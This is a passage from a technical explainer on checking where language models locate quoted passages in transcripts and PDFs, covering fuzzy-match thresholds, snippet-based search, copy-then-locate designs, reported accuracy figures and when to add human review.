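"The ayes have it" and "The noes have it" announce opposite results, but they differ in two of 16 characters and are 88% similar. Short sentences often come this close by chance, and a transcript of 2,772 sentences has many that could. The check also compares the request with a passage the model chose, which is likely to resemble it more than a random passage would.

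Longer passages have the opposite problem, because small edits accumulate. Suppose that rewording has changed half of all sentences, leaving each of those 82% similar to the original, and that all sentences are equally long. The average similarity is then 91%, the same as for McCammon's reworded passages. The table shows how often a program would accept the correct location:

| Threshold | One-sentence passages accepted | Ten-sentence passages accepted |
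|---|---|---|
| 100% (exact match) | 50% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 85% | 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

A ten-sentence passage usually scores close to the average, so it nearly always fails a threshold above 91% and nearly always passes one well below it. Scores for single sentences vary more. In this example, the threshold must be 82% or lower to accept all the reworded single sentences, but a threshold that low would also accept "The noes have it" as a match for "The ayes have it".

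A long passage can also score high despite a serious difference. If nine of ten equally long sentences match and the transcript lacks the tenth, the similarity is about 90%. A program that must confirm the whole passage should therefore also compare it sentence by sentence. Numbers and words such as "not" need an exact comparison in passages of any length, because changing one barely lowers the score.

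Boundary errors lower the similarity score more for short passages. If the model finds the right place but includes one extra sentence of the same length as the others, the similarity falls to 50% for a one-sentence passage but only to 91% for a ten-sentence passage. McCammon found that 12% to 16% of replies were off by one sentence when the transcript was in JSON and the request came last. Before rejecting a location, the program should try adding or removing a sentence at each end.

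The best approach is probably to set a separate threshold for each passage length, using reworded passages that are present and null targets that have close matches. Both sets should come from different documents than the final test, or the measured error rates will be too low.

### Searching before the model answers

Text search can also narrow down the transcript before the model sees it. McCammon's two-stage method does this:

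1. The program removes the timestamps and keeps the transcript both as a list of sentences and as one joined text, recording where each sentence starts and ends in the joined version.
2. It cleans the quotation, for example by removing "Mr. Speaker".
3. It runs the two searches described earlier, keeping up to three sentences that score above 70% and the best-matching stretch of the joined text.
4. It works out which sentences that stretch covers.
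5. It expands each match into a snippet. The radius is the quotation's estimated number of sentences plus three to eight more, which gives 4 for a one-sentence quotation and 13 for a ten-sentence one. Overlapping snippets are merged, so there are at most four.
6. It restores the timestamps and sends only the snippets to the model, which returns the start and end times.

On average, the model received about 20 sentences instead of 2,772. The table shows how often each model located the 60 reworded passages, with three tries at each:

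| Model | Full transcript | Snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 72.2% | 93.3% |

The average cost per correct answer fell from 5.5 cents to 0.45 cents, and the average response time fell from 16 seconds to 8. The exact gains are uncertain because another table in the paper gives different results for the full transcript, including 87.8% for Flash and 92.8% for GPT-5. Every model improves under both sets of figures.

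Two models located all 60 passages, so the snippets must have included the right text each time, and the search step caused no false negatives in this test. By the rule of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. The passages were only lightly reworded, and the search might miss more if the wording differed further.

### What snippets could do to false positives

The two-stage method can report that a passage is absent without calling the model. If neither search finds a candidate, the program returns a failure. But McCammon gives a threshold only for the sentence search. Without a threshold, the search of the joined text would always return the closest match, however poor, and the program would never report a failure.

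This matters most for long passages, which score low against any single sentence. RapidFuzz's standard score counts only insertions and deletions and divides them by the combined length of both texts, so a quotation of two equally long sentences scores 67% against either one. Finding longer quotations depends almost entirely on the joined search, whose threshold the paper doesn't state. The Gemini models also made their false positives at these longer lengths.

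McCammon tested absent passages only with the full transcript, so the paper has no false-positive rate for the two-stage method. It is reasonable to expect a lower rate than with the full transcript, because a model can compare 20 sentences with the request more thoroughly than 2,772, and shortening the text nearly eliminated errors on present passages. In a check with unaltered wording and only three passages of each length, Flash-Lite located all the ten-sentence passages when it received snippets, up from 22% with the full transcript.

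Snippets could also raise the rate. They are the text most similar to the request, and the prompt in the last step tells the model to make a fuzzy match, which may suggest that a match exists. In the test on criminal charges in Victoria, models gave false answers more often when the other passages resembled the question. However, that test replaced unrelated passages with related ones, while McCammon's search only takes snippets from text already in the full transcript, so the effect could be smaller.

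A test on null targets would be more informative if it counted the program's search and the model's answers separately. Suppose the program finds no candidate for 60 of 100 null targets, and the model gives a location for 4 of the other 40. The model's false-positive rate on snippets is 10%, but the rate for the whole pipeline is 4%. Publishing only the 4% figure would hide how often the model accepts a close match.

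### Letting the model copy and the code locate

In a different design, the model copies out text and code finds its position. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, uses this design in a system that summarises several news articles. For each claim it extracts, the model must copy a supporting quotation word for word. It never gives the quotation's position because, as Guan notes, models miscount positions.

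The code first looks for an exact copy of the quotation in the article. If there is none, it normalises case, spacing and punctuation and looks for the most similar stretch of text. The two must be at least 85% similar by the same insertion-and-deletion measure that RapidFuzz uses, or the code drops the claim. With Claude Opus 4.8, 97% of quotations matched. With Llama 3.1 70B, about 90% did, so about one in ten claims would have been lost at this step. Guan describes the loss as a small reduction in recall.

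Weaker models can misquote much more often. In *Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026), a model with one billion parameters quoted its sources accurately only 38.8% of the time. *Verifiable by Construction* checked the quotations that 14 models gave for clinical claims, and the share that passed ranged from 66.2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 100% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its check accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the pieces occur in the right order, but ignores pieces shorter than ten characters because they could match almost anywhere.

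In passage search, the program has to check that the copied text appears in the document and then compare it with the request. The first check catches only invented text. For example, a model asked for the farmers' sentence might copy "I ask my colleagues to vote yes" from the transcript. The code would find an exact match at 23,800 to 27,000, but the result would still be a false positive because the request was for a different sentence.

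The clinical study shows how large the gap between these two checks can be, although it compared meaning rather than wording. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but they fully supported only 37.8% of the claims they accompanied. One claim was that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation included only the recommendation to take it, not when to start.

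A text search can also find the wrong copy of a repeated sentence such as "I yield back". Guan lists this as one of the system's remaining faults. The program should report all the copies or use the speaker's name to choose one.

### Locating quotations in scientific PDFs

*Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* accepts an approximate match only for quotations of at least five words or symbols. It first normalises the quotation and the page and looks for an exact match. If that fails and the quotation is long enough, it compares the quotation with stretches of the page that are 70% to 130% as long. The score is the number of words that match in order, divided by the number of words in the longer of the two texts, and it must be at least 0.8.

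A minimum length for approximate matching helps with short quotations, but it doesn't catch changed numbers in longer ones. "The ayes have it" has only four words, so the rule would require an exact match and correctly reject "The noes have it". "This bill would repair forty bridges in the United States" has ten words, so the version with "fifty" would score 0.9 and pass.

The method located 17,213 of 18,580 quotations from 1,020 chemistry papers, or 92.6%, although the paper's results table gives 92.1%. Six people from the researchers' laboratory then checked nearly all the results by eye:

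| Method | Correct | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and word alignment | 91.9% | 7.9% |
| Ordinary PDF text search | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| Lookup in a prepared index of text boxes | 19.1% | 80.9% |

Ordinary search failed so often because PDFs break up lines, split off superscripts and encode the same symbol in different ways. Normalising the text improved the results more than word alignment did.

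The full method did best on quotations of 81 to 160 characters, while ordinary search did best on those of 41 to 80. The index did worse as quotations got longer, but slightly outperformed the full method on the shortest ones.

The quotations were supposed to be in the papers, so most of the "not found" results are false negatives. The experiment shows that a strict search can miss more than half of the real matches. It included no deliberately absent quotations, so it can't measure how many false matches a tolerant search would accept.

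### Losing real matches

Raising the threshold removes more false positives but also rejects more correct locations. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the requested passages are absent. Take the earlier example of a model that locates 95% of present passages and has a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose a check rejects 80% of its false positives and 3% of its correct locations. For 1,000 requests, the results are:

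| Share of requests that are null targets | False positives removed | Correct locations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 of 5 | 26 of 855 |
| 50% | 20 of 25 | 14 of 475 |
| 90% | 36 of 45 | 3 of 95 |

When most of the passages are in the document, the check discards about six genuine quotations for every false one. That may still be acceptable for the podcast, whose producers can use another quotation but would be embarrassed to play the wrong clip. A journalist looking for one particular statement might prefer to see the doubtful match.

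Using two thresholds avoids some of this loss. The program accepts locations above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and has a person listen to the clips in between. For single sentences, the thresholds might be 95% and 70%. The reviewer needs to see the request next to the transcript, with the differences marked and a sentence or two of context on either side.

Some cases need a person's review regardless of the match score. If a number, a name or a "not" differs, the transcription software may have misheard it, and someone has to listen to the recording to find out. A person should also choose between two passages that match almost equally well, unless either one is acceptable. When the model answers "absent" but text search finds a close match, the answer may be a false negative, which checking only reported locations would miss.

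McCammon suggests passing a case to a larger model when confidence is low or the candidates disagree. This costs less than human review, but the larger model may make the same mistake, so it should also be tested on null targets first.
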